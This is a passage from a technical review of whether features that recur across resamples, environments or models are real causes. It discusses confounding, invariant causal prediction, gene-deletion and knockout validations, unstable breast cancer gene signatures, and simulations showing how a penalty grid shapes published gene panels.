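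The simulated data included every true feature. In a real study, the analyst usually doesn't know which causes went unmeasured, or whether a feature that predicts the outcome because it is correlated with one of them should count as a false discovery.

High scores in these tests also don't show that a method finds causes. Nir and Keinan generated the features first and calculated the outcome from them, so their true features were causes of the outcome. Xiang and colleagues instead assigned each case to one of two classes and then drew features whose averages depended on the class, so their true features were effects of the outcome. Selecting a true feature counts as a success in both simulations, but changing that feature would alter the outcome only in Nir and Keinan's.

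## Recurrence as evidence of causes in the world

A feature can appear in every resample and still have no effect on the outcome. One common reason is confounding, in which an unmeasured variable influences both the feature and the outcome. More resamples can't remove confounding, because the unmeasured variable shaped the original data.

### Why confounding survives resampling

Suppose unmeasured inflammation, U, raises both the level of a blood protein, X, and the severity of a disease, Y. X equals U plus noise, and Y equals U plus separate noise, where U and both noise terms have variance 1. X and Y then have a correlation of 0.5, although changing X would not affect Y. With 200 patients, the test statistic for X is typically about 8. By the earlier formula for single tests, more than 99.99 percent of resamples, whether bootstrap samples or half-samples, would select X.

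Another 200 patients from the same population would give the same result, because inflammation affects them too. If the researchers measured U and added it to the regression, the coefficient of X would fall to about zero. But they could not tell from the selection count that U was missing.

To draw a causal conclusion from a count without random assignment, an analyst has to add assumptions about how the data arose. For example, if the dataset includes every common cause and the outcome influences none of the features, then a feature that still predicts the outcome once all the others are known is a direct cause. Recurrence across resamples can help show that the dependence is not an accident of sampling, but the causal conclusion comes from the assumptions.

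### Invariance across environments

Resamples of one dataset all describe the same conditions. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposes using data from different conditions, called environments. One environment might be ordinary cells and another might be cells in which experimenters have altered some genes. The outcome should depend on its direct causes in the same way in both environments, as long as nobody has interfered with the outcome itself.

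In the linear version, a set A of features is invariant if a single set of coefficients γ works in every environment e:

Y^e = μ + Σ_{k∈A} γ_k · X_k^e + ε^e,

where the noise ε^e has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the features in A. The method, called invariant causal prediction, has three steps.

1. Test every possible set of features for invariance at significance level α.
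2. Keep the sets that the test doesn't reject.
3. Report only the features that belong to all of the kept sets.

Let A* be the true set of direct causes. If A* is invariant, every reported feature is in A* with probability at least 1 − α. This follows from the test of A* alone, which passes with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, A* is one of the kept sets, so any feature that belongs to all of them must be in A*. The method therefore needs no correction for the number of sets it tests, even though ten features give 1,024 sets.

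With only one environment, the method identifies no causes. The outcome has the same distribution in every environment, so the test accepts the empty set, which contains no features. Apart from errors in the tests, the same happens if an analyst randomly divides one dataset into 100 parts and treats them as 100 environments, so agreement among the parts gives this method no evidence about causes.

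### A marker that predicts better but fails the test

*Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which an outcome Y has a cause C and an effect M, the marker. Y equals C plus noise of variance 1, and M equals 2Y plus its own noise. C and the noise in M each have variance 1 in environment 1 and variance 4 in environment 2. The table shows the best linear prediction of Y from each set of features.

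| Features used | Coefficients, environment 1 | Coefficients, environment 2 | Error variance, environments 1 and 2 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 and 5 | No |
| M | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.22 and 0.83 | No |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| M and C | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.25 and 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.50 | No |

Only the set containing C alone passes, so the method reports C. A selection count would favour M, as it favoured the blood marker over the cause in the earlier example. M has the stronger correlation with Y in both environments (0.94 against 0.71 in the first, 0.91 against 0.89 in the second), so a lasso that kept one feature would select M both times. Even recurrence across changed conditions is weak evidence of a cause unless the analyst also checks that the relation stays the same. Comparing coefficients would not be enough here, because the coefficient of M hardly changes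 and only the change in error variance rules M out.

The method also handles the inflammation example correctly if the environments differ in the right way. Suppose a second laboratory measures the protein less precisely, so the noise in X has variance 4 instead of 1. The coefficient of X falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the method rejects X. The distribution of Y stays the same, so the empty set of predictors passes and the method identifies no cause of Y.

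### When invariance can mislead

The guarantee fails if a change of environment acts directly on the outcome, if a hidden variable influences both the outcome and its causes, or if the linear model is inadequate. Peters and colleagues argue that in these cases the method will often reject every set and so identify no causes. They also describe an extension that allows hidden variables if the environments don't depend on them, but its general form is very slow to compute.

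The method can still produce a false claim. Suppose X measures inflammation almost perfectly, and inflammation varies twice as widely in one hospital as in another. Y then depends on X in nearly the same way in both hospitals, with a coefficient of about 1 and an error variance of about 1. The variance of Y is 2 in one hospital and 5 in the other, so the empty set fails. The method would identify X as a cause, although a drug that lowered X alone would not help. To expose the error, the researchers would need an environment in which something changes X without changing inflammation.

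Near-copies cause a different problem. If two features are exact copies of the true cause, each one alone forms an invariant set. The two sets have no member in common, so the method reports neither feature. A selection count can also miss both, because the copies split the votes. The method's failure to report a feature is therefore not evidence that the feature has no effect.

In simulations, Peters and colleagues compared the method with several others in 100 settings, generating 1,000 datasets for each. The method's output included a false cause in at most about 5 percent of datasets, as intended, while every other method exceeded 40 percent in some settings. But it was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, while a method that uses non-normal noise to infer the direction of causation was best in 54.

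### Finding environments in observational data

Researchers can sometimes obtain different environments without an experiment, by splitting observational data on a variable that the outcome doesn't influence, such as one fixed earlier in time. Peters and colleagues did this with data on 4,739 American pupils to study what leads people to complete a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college. Of 8,192 possible sets of features, 1,565 passed the test at the 90 percent confidence level. Two features had effects clearly different from zero in every set that passed. A higher test score made a degree more likely, and having a father without a college degree made it less likely.

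This resembles a recurrence count with a threshold of 100 percent, except that it counts across rival explanations that passed a test, not across resamples. The researchers had no experiment to check the answer against. An unmeasured trait such as motivation could raise both test scores and the chance of a degree, and the assumption that no such trait matters does not come from the data.

Geneticists sometimes count recurrence across populations. *The Impact of Stability Considerations on Genetic Fine-Mapping* describes a method for choosing which of several correlated DNA variants affects a gene's activity. It uses five groups of 86 to 92 people, from Utah, Finland, Britain, Tuscany and the Yoruba people of West Africa. The method selects the variant that has a positive probability of being causal in the most groups, and breaks ties by the probability in the combined data. Correlations between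 neighbouring variants differ among populations, so a variant that is only a proxy for the true cause in one group may not be one in another. Agreement across such groups is therefore more informative than agreement across resamples. But the method doesn't require the variant to have the same effect in each group, so a proxy that keeps some association in every group could still be selected.

### Yeast strains with deleted genes

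Gene deletions allow a direct check, because researchers can remove a supposed cause and measure what happens. Peters and colleagues used data on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. For each target gene, a boosting algorithm chose ten candidate causes. They then tested sets of up to three candidates for invariance between ordinary yeast and the deletion strains. They divided the deletions into three groups and held out each group in turn, so no prediction used the experiment that would test it.

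A prediction counted as correct if deleting the supposed cause pushed the target's activity into the lowest or highest 1 percent of its values in ordinary yeast. About 9.2 percent of random guesses would meet this standard. The method made eight predictions that the data could test, so the researchers compared them with the top eight from each of the other methods.

| Method | Data used | Correct out of 8 |
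|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | Ordinary yeast and deletions | 6 |
| Causal graph search (GIES) | Ordinary yeast and deletions | 2 |
| Causal graph method (IDA) | Ordinary yeast | 2 |
| Correlation | Ordinary yeast | 1 |
| Correlation | Ordinary yeast and deletions | 2 |
| Random guessing, on average | None | 0.7 |

If the eight guesses were independent, chance alone would produce six or more correct ones about once in 70,000 attempts. Access to the deletion data doesn't explain the success, since the graph search also used them. With the lasso as the screening algorithm, five of eight predictions were still correct, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. The test doesn't show how many of the boosting algorithm's top candidates would have been correct without the invariance check.

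The hit rate depended more on how well the model had to fit. When the researchers loosened that requirement, the number of predictions rose from eight to 21, but only nine of the 21 were correct, which is still well above chance. The method never counted selections across resamples, so its success is evidence for comparing environments but not for or against recurrence counts.

### Ranking causes by how often they recur

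Stekhoven, Moraes and colleagues (2012), in *Causal stability ranking*, combined a recurrence count with a causal model, using only observational data. The causal part is IDA, from the table above, which assumes that arrows from causes to effects form no loops and that no hidden variable influences two measured ones.

IDA first links every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two variables are independent once some group of others is known. Patterns in the remaining dependences fix the direction of some links but usually leave others open, so several graphs fit the data. The method calculates a gene's effect under each graph and takes the smallest absolute value. If one graph gives an effect of 0.6 and another reverses the link and gives zero, the result is zero. The result is a lower bound on the size of the effect, so zero doesn't mean the gene has no effect.

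Causal stability ranking repeats this on 100 random half-samples. For a range of values of q, it counts how often each gene's lower bound is among the q largest. It then orders the genes by their median rank.

Stekhoven and colleagues used the method to look for genes that control flowering time in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, applying it to 47 gene activity profiles that each covered 21,326 genes. The top 25 included five genes that biologists already knew to affect flowering, three of them from a curated list of 119. If all 119 were among the measured genes, a random list of 25 would include three or more of them with a probability of about 0.0004. The paper gives a smaller probability, below 0.00001, but by either figure the top 25 contains far more known regulators than expected by chance.

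The error bound is much less reassuring. It uses the stability selection formula, which assumes exchangeability, and limits the expected number of false selections as a fraction of all genes. The reported bound for the top gene is 0.0032. With 21,326 genes, that allows about 68 expected false selections, nearly three times the length of the list. The evidence for the ranking therefore has to come from experiments.

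### Knocking out the top-ranked plant genes

Mutant seeds were readily available for 13 of the top 25 genes that had no known role in flowering. Poor seed viability and other practical problems left nine mutants to test. Stekhoven and colleagues compared each with control plants on up to three measures: days until the flower stem appeared under short days, the same under long days, and the number of leaves under long days.

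| Position in the ranking | Gene | Number of tests | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *PDR12* | 3 | 0.26 |
| 8 | *ATGH9B5* | 3 | 0.02 |
| 9 | PPR protein | 2 | 0.47 |
| 10 | F-box protein | 1 | 0.18 |
| 11 | LRR protein | 3 | 0.03 |
| 19 | Peroxidase | 1 | 0.18 |
| 20 | *OTLD1* | 3 | 0.03 |
| 22 | Cupin protein | 2 | 0.12 |
| 25 | *PDH-E1 BETA* | 3 | 0.04 |

Four of the nine mutants differed from the controls at the 5 percent level on at least one measure. If no gene had an effect and the tests were independent, there would be about one such mutant on average, and four or more about 1 percent of the time. This suggests that some of the effects are real, but not which ones. Stekhoven and colleagues did not correct for the 21 tests because the samples were small and they wanted to preserve power. None of the p-values is below about 0.0024, the threshold under a standard correction.

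More importantly, the experiment included no randomly chosen genes. Knocking out an arbitrary gene may also slow a plant's growth and delay its flowering, so the fair baseline could be higher than one in nine. A failed test is also weak evidence against a gene, because plants often have a duplicate gene that can take over its function.

Within the list, a higher rank did not go with a better result. The four genes with a significant effect had an average position of 16, and the other five averaged 12.6. Nine genes from the top of one ranking are too few to show that rank is uninformative, but they provide no support for using rank to choose among the top 25. Nobody knocked out lower-ranked genes for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the count predicted the results.

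### What subsampling added in yeast

A second test by Stekhoven and colleagues does isolate the contribution of the count. They used 63 profiles of ordinary yeast and 234 of strains with altered genes, covering 5,361 genes. Each method ranked possible effects using only the profiles of ordinary yeast. They treated the largest 5 percent of effects in the altered strains as true, so random guessing would be right about 5 percent of the time.

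Causal stability ranking found more true effects than plain IDA at the same number of false ones. Since the two methods differ mainly in the repeated subsampling, this is evidence that recurrence can make a causal estimate more reliable. Both also did clearly better than simple correlation, the lasso and a related regression method, so the causal model helped too. But the regression methods ran without subsampling, so the test doesn't show whether counting selections across subsamples would have improved them by a similar amount.

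This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, Stekhoven and colleagues followed the approach of an earlier yeast validation of IDA, and Meinshausen and colleagues warn that this validation depends heavily on how a true effect is defined. They propose a stricter standard, under which both the altered gene and its target must fall outside the range of all the other data. Second, IDA's advantage was not evident in the larger yeast dataset that Peters and colleagues used. Two of its top eight predictions were correct, which the researchers judged no better than random guessing. However, that comparison involved only eight predictions and didn't include the version with subsampling.

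Stekhoven and colleagues recommend their method for deciding which experiments to run first. They say it is not a tool for confirming causes, because nobody can check its assumptions from the data.

### Interactions that recur across forests

Some effects depend on combinations of features. *Iterative Random Forests to detect predictive and stable high-order interactions* (2017) describes a way to find combinations that recur. The method fits a random forest, then fits another that gives more weight to the features that were important in the first. After several rounds, it searches for sets of features that often occur together on the path from the top of a tree to a leaf. It repeats the search on many bootstrap resamples. A combination's stability score is the share of resamples in which the search finds it.

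*Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests* (2021) gives theoretical support for a related count. Imagine choosing a random tree and walking down from the top, turning left or right with equal probability at each split. The count is the probability that the walk uses every feature in a given set, each in a given direction. Apart from error terms, this probability is at least 0.5^s for a true interaction of s features. For a set that is neither an interaction nor a union of several, it is at most

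0.5^s · (1 − C/2),

where C depends on the data. The factor 0.5^s arises because the walk has to turn the right way at s different features. For a pair of features, the benchmark is 25 percent, and if C were 0.2, a false pair could reach at most 22.5 percent. An analyst who required a pair to appear on most paths would therefore reject every true pair.

The theorem concerns paths through trees fitted to one dataset, so it doesn't give a threshold for the stability score, which counts bootstrap resamples. The interactions it defines as true are also part of the rule that links the features to the expected outcome, and this rule can include features that are only proxies for a hidden cause.

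### Silencing pairs of genes in heart muscle cells

In *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested recurrent interactions in the laboratory. They studied how genes jointly affect the mass of the heart's left ventricle, using scans and DNA from 29,661 UK Biobank participants. The work later appeared in *Nature Cardiovascular Research*.

The researchers did most of the narrowing before fitting any forest. They started with about 15 million DNA variants and kept the 1,405 with the strongest individual associations. The forest then learned to distinguish people with high heart mass from people with low heart mass. It was right about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Individual variants were too unstable to rank, so the researchers grouped them by the genes they were near.

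The recurrence count served as a filter. An interaction needed a stability score above 0.5 across 50 bootstrap resamples and had to pass two related checks. It then had to distinguish people with high and low heart mass in a permutation test, with a p-value below 0.1 under each of three definitions of "high" and "low". The final ranking used these p-values, not the stability scores. Three interactions remained, all involving a location near the gene *CCDC141*.

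Genetic data rule out reverse causation, because the size of a person's heart can't change the DNA they inherited. Ancestry could still be a hidden common cause, so the researchers restricted the study to one ancestry group and adjusted the initial screening for remaining ancestry differences. These design choices support a causal interpretation much more than the bootstrap count does.

The researchers then silenced genes in human heart muscle cells grown from stem cells. Some cells carried a mutation that causes an enlarged heart, and others were healthy. Cells treated with scrambled RNA, which targets no gene, served as controls. The table shows how much median cell size fell for the top-ranked pair, *CCDC141* and *IGF1R*.

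| Cells | *IGF1R* silenced | *CCDC141* silenced | Sum of the two | Both silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 6.6% | No effect | 6.6% | 9.3% |
| Diseased | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

In healthy cells, silencing both genes had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, which supports an interaction. In diseased cells, the joint effect on median cell size equals that sum. The paper nevertheless reports strong statistical evidence against simple addition in both types of cell (p < 0.0001). Changes elsewhere in the size distribution may explain this, since silencing both genes affected large cells more than small ones. The paper reports similar evidence for a second pair, *CCDC141* and *TTN*. The third pair was not silenced.

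The experiment is good evidence that these genes affect the size of heart muscle cells, but it doesn't show that the recurrence count was what identified them. Earlier studies had already linked *CCDC141* and *TTN* to heart mass individually, and *IGF1R* encodes a receptor for a growth factor, so silencing it might shrink cells whatever its stability score. The forest did contribute, because no variant near *IGF1R* had passed the usual significance threshold in the initial screening. To test the count itself, the researchers would also have had to silence pairs with low stability scores.

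### Plausible and reproducible results without an intervention

For many outcomes, researchers cannot test causes by intervening in a laboratory. Arambepola, Gething and Cameron (2020), in *Nonparametric Causal Feature Selection for Spatiotemporal Risk Mapping of Malaria Incidence*, studied which of 40 features, such as elevation and temperature in recent months, directly affect malaria incidence in Madagascar. They repeatedly drew subsamples of data from 2,801 health facilities, estimated a causal graph from each and counted how often each feature appeared as a direct cause of incidence. They describe the resulting proportion as "simply a relative ranking of features", not the probability that a feature is a direct cause.

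The rankings were very stable, with an average correlation of 0.87 across 13 overlapping periods, compared with 0.13 and 0.21 for two versions of a standard regression method. They were also plausible, since elevation and dryness affect where mosquitoes can breed. Arambepola and colleagues caution against treating this plausibility as validation. They also note that an unobserved common cause is more likely to make the algorithm keep a false link than drop a true one. A confounded feature can therefore recur across graphs, just as it can across regressions.

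Agreement between independent datasets may not settle whether a causal claim is true. *Predicting Causal Relationships from Biological Data* applied causal discovery methods to measurements of signalling proteins in human immune cells. The predictions were reproducible across datasets from two studies, but they often disagreed with a standard database of biological pathways. The database may be incomplete or wrong for these cells, or the methods may make the same mistake in both studies. Reproducibility can't distinguish these explanations.

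*Ten quick tips for causal analysis of biomedical omics data* recommends checking causal conclusions under different assumptions and in independent data, then testing them by experiment. For gene regulation, it suggests screens that use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter many genes and measure how other genes respond.

Such screens still need a careful definition of success. *dotears* compared methods for estimating causal graphs on the 100 most variable genes in one very large screen. It counted a predicted link as correct if reducing the activity of either gene changed the other, so a link pointing the wrong way could count as correct. It also didn't examine recurrence counts. Researchers could test these in a screen of this size by computing the counts from unaltered cells and then comparing hit rates for genes with high, middling and low counts. Matching those genes on the strength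 of their original association would show whether the count predicts anything that a single fit does not.

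## What published gene panels keep and lose

Biomarker studies usually end with a gene panel, a short list of genes that the researchers propose for diagnosis, prognosis or further experiments. Breast cancer researchers learned more than twenty years ago that these lists change easily.

### Gene lists that change with the patients

By the early 2000s, several groups had published lists of genes whose activity predicted the course of breast cancer, but the lists had few genes in common. One list of 456 genes and another of 231 shared only 17. The groups had studied different patients with different equipment and methods, which could have explained the small overlap. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) removed those differences by applying one group's method repeatedly to a single dataset of 96 patients and 5,852 genes.

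The method ranks genes by their correlation with whether the cancer spread within five years, and keeps the top 70. Ein-Dor and colleagues ran it on random groups of 77 patients. Any two groups had at least 58 patients in common, yet their lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. With bootstrap samples of 77, which overlap less, the average fell to 12.2. Two random lists would share about 0.8 genes, so the method finds a real signal, but most of the genes on one list are missing from another.

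The top-ranked genes change from sample to sample because many genes correlate about equally well with the outcome. At a false discovery rate of 10 percent, 1,234 genes correlated with it. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, and a correlation measured on 77 patients varies by about 0.1 from sample to sample. If one gene has a true correlation of 0.4 and another has 0.3, with independent errors, the weaker gene will rank higher about 24 percent of the time. Ein-Dor and colleagues counted how often each gene reached the top 70 across 10,000 random training sets, and even some genes ranked around 1,000th had a noticeable chance of doing so.

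Different gene lists can predict outcome equally well, so good predictions don't show that a list contains the right genes. With the original training patients, seven other groups of 70 genes predicted outcome as well as the top 70 did, including the group ranked 701st to 770th. Ein-Dor and colleagues concluded that a gene on a prognostic list isn't necessarily important in the disease. They added that a gene controlling the spread of only one tumour subtype might never rank highly across all patients, however large the study.

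### Random genes that predict survival

*Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) compared 47 published gene sets with random sets of the same size, using data from 295 patients. Of the published sets, 28 did not predict survival significantly better than random ones, and 11 did worse than the typical random set. A set of genes that respond to laughter after a meal was significantly associated with survival, as were more than 90 percent of random sets with over 100 genes.

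Cell division is the likely confounder. Tumours whose cells divide quickly tend to have worse outcomes, and 58 percent of the measured genes correlated with an index of cell division. When Venet and colleagues adjusted the data for this index, most of the association with survival disappeared. Removing the known cell-division genes from a set was not enough to remove the confounding, because so many other genes also correlate with cell division. Venet and colleagues point out that the published sets can still be useful in the clinic, since a marker can be accurate without revealing how the disease works. They also stress that they did not show that cell division drives the cancer.

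*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* replied that the laughter set and two other unrelated sets had fairly weak effects and had been tested in only one group of patients, and that a random set that predicts survival in one group will fail in others. But Venet and colleagues had also analysed a second group, in which about half of 1,890 gene sets from all areas of biomedicine predicted survival too. The 47 published sets had almost the same order of strength in both groups. Cell division is related to survival in both, so agreement between the groups can't rule out cell division as the explanation.

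### How recent studies use the counts

Teng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and molecular typing of disulfidptosis-related biomarkers in anaplastic thyroid carcinoma*, looked for markers of an aggressive thyroid cancer. They chose five genes that three algorithms all selected, then refitted one of the algorithms, the lasso, to 100 bootstrap resamples. The lasso selected the five genes in 98, 72, 58, 46 and 39 percent of the resamples. Teng and colleagues write that these results "fully demonstrate the importance and stability" of the genes. But the lasso had already helped choose the genes, so it is not surprising that it selected them again. Teng and colleagues also describe the next gene's frequency, 37 percent, as significantly lower. With 100 resamples, each frequency has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

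Their later results also give no sign that a higher frequency meant better evidence. *COL1A2*, at 72 percent, was more active in tumours in the gene data, but its protein levels tended to be lower in tumours in a separate set of tissue samples. The only gene they silenced in the laboratory, *ATP1B3*, had the lowest frequency of the five, and silencing it slowed the growth of cancer cells.

Other studies measure a gene's recurrence across algorithms instead of resamples. *Leveraging Multi-Model Machine Learning Algorithms for Tumor–Normal Classification and Discovery of Biomarkers* combines importance scores from seven types of classifier and prioritises the genes that repeatedly rank highly, calling them "high-confidence candidate diagnostic biomarkers". *Incorporating WGCNA and Machine Learning to Identify ADAP2*, a study of sepsis, sorts genes into confidence tiers by how many of five algorithms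 select them. Four of the five are forms of linear regression, so if a gene suits linear models, all four can select it for nearly the same reason.

### Ten thousand models of one dataset

Bensmail measured what happens to individual genes when analysts combine models with different settings. The data came from the public Cancer Genome Atlas and included 9,186 tumour samples and 727 normal tissue samples. The models had to distinguish tumour from normal tissue using the activity of the 1,000 most variable genes.

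The models were logistic regressions with a ridge penalty, which keeps every gene in the model, so an analyst has to select genes by ranking them. Bensmail scored the genes in each model with both LIME and SHAP, averaging over 200 test patients, and took the top 50. The results below use LIME unless stated otherwise.

Bensmail fitted ridge models at 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 random splits of the data, for 10,000 models in total. Models from the same split were trained on the same patients. A ridge model has only one best solution for a given dataset and penalty, so models from the same split differ only because of their penalties, apart from some sampling noise in the LIME scores.

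Average accuracy was 98.4 percent. The strongly penalised models were 0.21 percentage points more accurate than the weakly penalised ones, and Bensmail, following earlier work, treats any difference below one point as negligible. That tolerance is generous here because the models misclassified only about 1.6 percent of samples, so a gap of 0.21 points means that the weakly penalised models made roughly 14 percent more errors. They were less accurate in 96 of the 100 splits. Still, models from the two groups made the same prediction about 99 percent of the time, and an analyst comparing accuracies would have little reason to suspect that they relied on different genes.

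The gene *HMGCS2* was in the top 50 of the strongly penalised models in 73 of 100 splits and never in the top 50 of the weakly penalised ones. *CCK* was in the top 50 of the strongly penalised models in 2 splits and of the weakly penalised ones in 87. The rankings changed gradually as the penalty weakened. Bensmail found almost no difference between the two groups of models in the biological pathways their genes belong to, although the test could not have detected small differences.

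Bensmail leaves the cause of the change open, but the formula for ridge regression suggests one. In the linear version with standardised features, the coefficients are

β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X holds the gene measurements, y the outcome and λ the penalty strength. As λ becomes very large, this approaches Xᵀy/λ, and each gene's coefficient depends only on its own correlation with the outcome. When λ is small, the term XᵀX adjusts each gene for all the others. A strong penalty therefore favours genes that are associated with cancer on their own, while a weak one favours genes that add something the other genes lack. These correspond to two of the meanings of "important" that the first section separated, and an analyst who sets the penalty by accuracy alone is choosing between them without knowing it.

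Bensmail checked the 12 genes most typical of each group across 30 sites that had collected the samples, and the results are consistent with this. Ten of the strong-penalty genes differed between tumours and normal tissue in the same direction at most sites, compared with only five of the weak-penalty genes. Another five weak-penalty genes differed in opposite directions at different sites, as genes specific to one type of tissue would.

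### How the grid determines the panel

Analysts often try a range of penalties, called a grid, and some average the resulting explanations instead of choosing one model. Bensmail simulated 50 practitioners who do this. Each drew ten of the 100 splits and took ten penalties from each, giving 100 models. Each practitioner then averaged the models' attribution scores, keeping their signs, and reported the 50 genes with the largest averages.

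To find out how well such a panel describes any real model, Bensmail defines its panel provenance. If P is the set of genes in the panel and T_i is the top 50 of model i, then

prov(P) = max_i |P ∩ T_i| / |P|.

A provenance of 1 means one of the models contains the whole panel. The average here was 0.82, so the closest model contained about 41 of the 50 genes. With SHAP, the closest model contained about 42. High provenance doesn't mean the genes are right, because the whole panel can come from a model that relies on the wrong genes.

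Which model comes closest depends on where the practitioner centres the grid. The software expresses the penalty as C, the inverse of its strength, so a small C means a strong penalty. Bensmail moved a grid of fixed width to seven positions and simulated 50 practitioners at each. The table shows four of these. The 11 "strong-penalty genes" reliably reach the top 50 only in the most strongly penalised models, and the four "weak-penalty genes" do so only in weakly penalised ones.

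| Centre of the grid (C) | C of the closest model, median | Strong-penalty genes in the panel | Weak-penalty genes in the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.033 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16% | 100% |

Across all 350 practitioners, the Spearman rank correlation between the centre of the grid and the C of the closest model was 0.92. Part of this follows from the design, because the closest model has to be one of the practitioner's own, and those move with the grid. Picking one of the 100 models at random would give a correlation of about 0.7. The changes in gene content are stronger evidence that the grid matters.

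For the main simulation, Bensmail used a grid from C = 0.01 to C = 10, which an analyst might reasonably choose. None of the 50 panels included *HMGCS2*. It typically ranked 113th in the average, compared with 44th among the strongly penalised models.

The choice of grid would also affect which genes a laboratory studies next. Bensmail gave 50 simulated researchers two grids each, centred at C = 0.01 and C = 10, with the same patients. The average accuracies of the two grids differed by 0.06 percentage points. Each researcher set aside 25 genes that rank highly at every penalty, treating them as known biology, and picked the top ten of the rest for each grid. On average, the two shortlists shared 2.4 genes.

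Averaging can also produce a combination of genes that none of the practitioner's models uses. For 43 of the 50 practitioners, the panel contained more of both the strong-penalty and the weak-penalty genes than any single model they had averaged. Each model's accuracy had been measured, but nobody had tested a model that relies on that combination.

### Recurrence compared with averaging

Bensmail then replaced averaging with a count, keeping every gene that ranked in the top 50 in at least a given share of the practitioner's 100 models. Raising that share shortens the panel, and a single model is more likely to contain every gene in a shorter panel. Bensmail therefore compared each panel with an averaged one cut to the same length.

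| Threshold | Genes kept | Share of the panel found in the closest model | Strong-penalty genes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56 | 79% | 46% |
| 50% | 37 | 95% | 7% |
| 70% | 24 | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 11 | 100% | 0% |

At the 30 percent threshold, counting kept 46 percent of the strong-penalty genes, compared with 36 percent for an averaged panel of the same length, a difference of about one gene out of 11. Counting also had slightly higher provenance. Results with SHAP were similar, with counting keeping 76 percent of a set of seven genes and averaging keeping 69 percent.

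At 70 percent, a common threshold in published work, the advantage had nearly disappeared. Both methods gave a panel whose genes all appeared in one real model and included none of the strong-penalty genes. With SHAP, counting still kept 11 percent of the strong-penalty genes, against 6 percent for the other method. A high threshold mostly keeps genes that every model ranks highly, whatever its penalty. The genes it leaves out may still be informative, as Barnard cautions about stability selection in general.

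High frequencies for individual genes don't guarantee that any model uses all of them together. If a panel has four genes and each is missing from a different quarter of the models, every gene has a frequency of 75 percent, but no model contains all four. This didn't happen in Bensmail's data at the 70 percent threshold, but ruling it out requires checking which genes each model contains.

### A vote weighted by the analyst's choices

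The strong-penalty genes disappear because of how the grid distributes the votes. Let w_c be the share of models with penalty c, and let f_j(c) be the share of those models that rank gene j in their top 50. The overall selection frequency is then

π_j = Σ_c w_c · f_j(c).

The data determine f_j(c), but the analyst sets w_c by choosing the grid. Of the ten penalties in the grid from 0.01 to 10, one is in the strongest range, two are in the middle and seven are in the weakest. If only the most strongly penalised models use a gene, its frequency can't exceed 10 percent, even if all of them use it.

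Suppose a hypothetical gene reaches the top 50 in 90 percent of the models with strong penalties, 30 percent of those with middle penalties and 10 percent of those with weak penalties. On a grid with one strong penalty, two middle ones and seven weak ones, its frequency is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22 percent. On a grid with seven strong penalties, two middle ones and one weak one, it is 70 percent. The gene would fail a 70 percent threshold on the first grid and pass it on the second, even though the patients and the models at each penalty are the same.

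Counting can avoid this loss. The original stability selection scores a feature by its highest frequency at any one penalty, so adding weak penalties can't lower the score a feature gets at a strong one. Bensmail's test pools the counts over the whole grid, so it doesn't apply to that rule. The integrated version by Melikechi and Miller averages over penalties, so its results can depend on how it weights the range. An analyst who pools the counts could still report the frequency at each penalty, which would show that *HMGCS2* recurs at only one end of the range.

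### Pooling three types of model

Researchers sometimes hope that a consensus among different types of model will be more trustworthy. Bensmail tested this by adding 10,000 neural networks and 10,000 boosted-tree models, with different random seeds and data splits, to the 10,000 logistic regressions. This test used a stricter definition that gave 16 strong-penalty genes and two weak-penalty genes.

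| Models | Genes kept at 70% | Strong-penalty genes (of 16) | Weak-penalty genes (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regressions | 23 | 5 | 2 |
| Neural networks | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Boosted trees | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| All three pooled | 19 | 6 | 0 |

The pooled panel was shorter than any of the others, and it lost both weak-penalty genes. At a 90 percent threshold, it kept only eight genes, none specific to either end of the range, while the boosted trees alone kept 11 of the strong-penalty genes.

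Each type of model supplied a third of the votes, so a gene that every boosted-tree model ranks in its top 50 still needs an average frequency of 55 percent in the other two types to reach 70 percent overall. Pooling can raise the frequency of some genes, but a high threshold removes those that only one type of model relies on.

The boosted trees, a very different type of model from ridge regression, also find most of the strong-penalty genes, so these genes are not peculiar to ridge regression. Bensmail treats this as agreement between models, not as evidence that the genes are biologically correct.

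### A published workflow, refitted 20 times

Bensmail designed all the models that the simulated practitioners used. Bensmail also reconstructed a published workflow, from Lewis and Kemp's *Integration of machine learning and genome-scale metabolic modeling identifies multi-omics biomarkers* (2021). Lewis and Kemp had used boosted trees to predict which of 915 tumours would resist radiation. They ranked the genes by average absolute SHAP value and identified 782 of 22,819 as significant. Earlier research had linked ten of their top 50 to the effects of radiation therapy.

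Bensmail matched all 915 patients and almost all of the genes, then refitted the model on 20 random splits. Bensmail then formed a panel from the 50 genes with the highest average absolute SHAP values over the 20 refits. This panel is therefore a reconstruction of what such a workflow would produce, not the list that Lewis and Kemp published.

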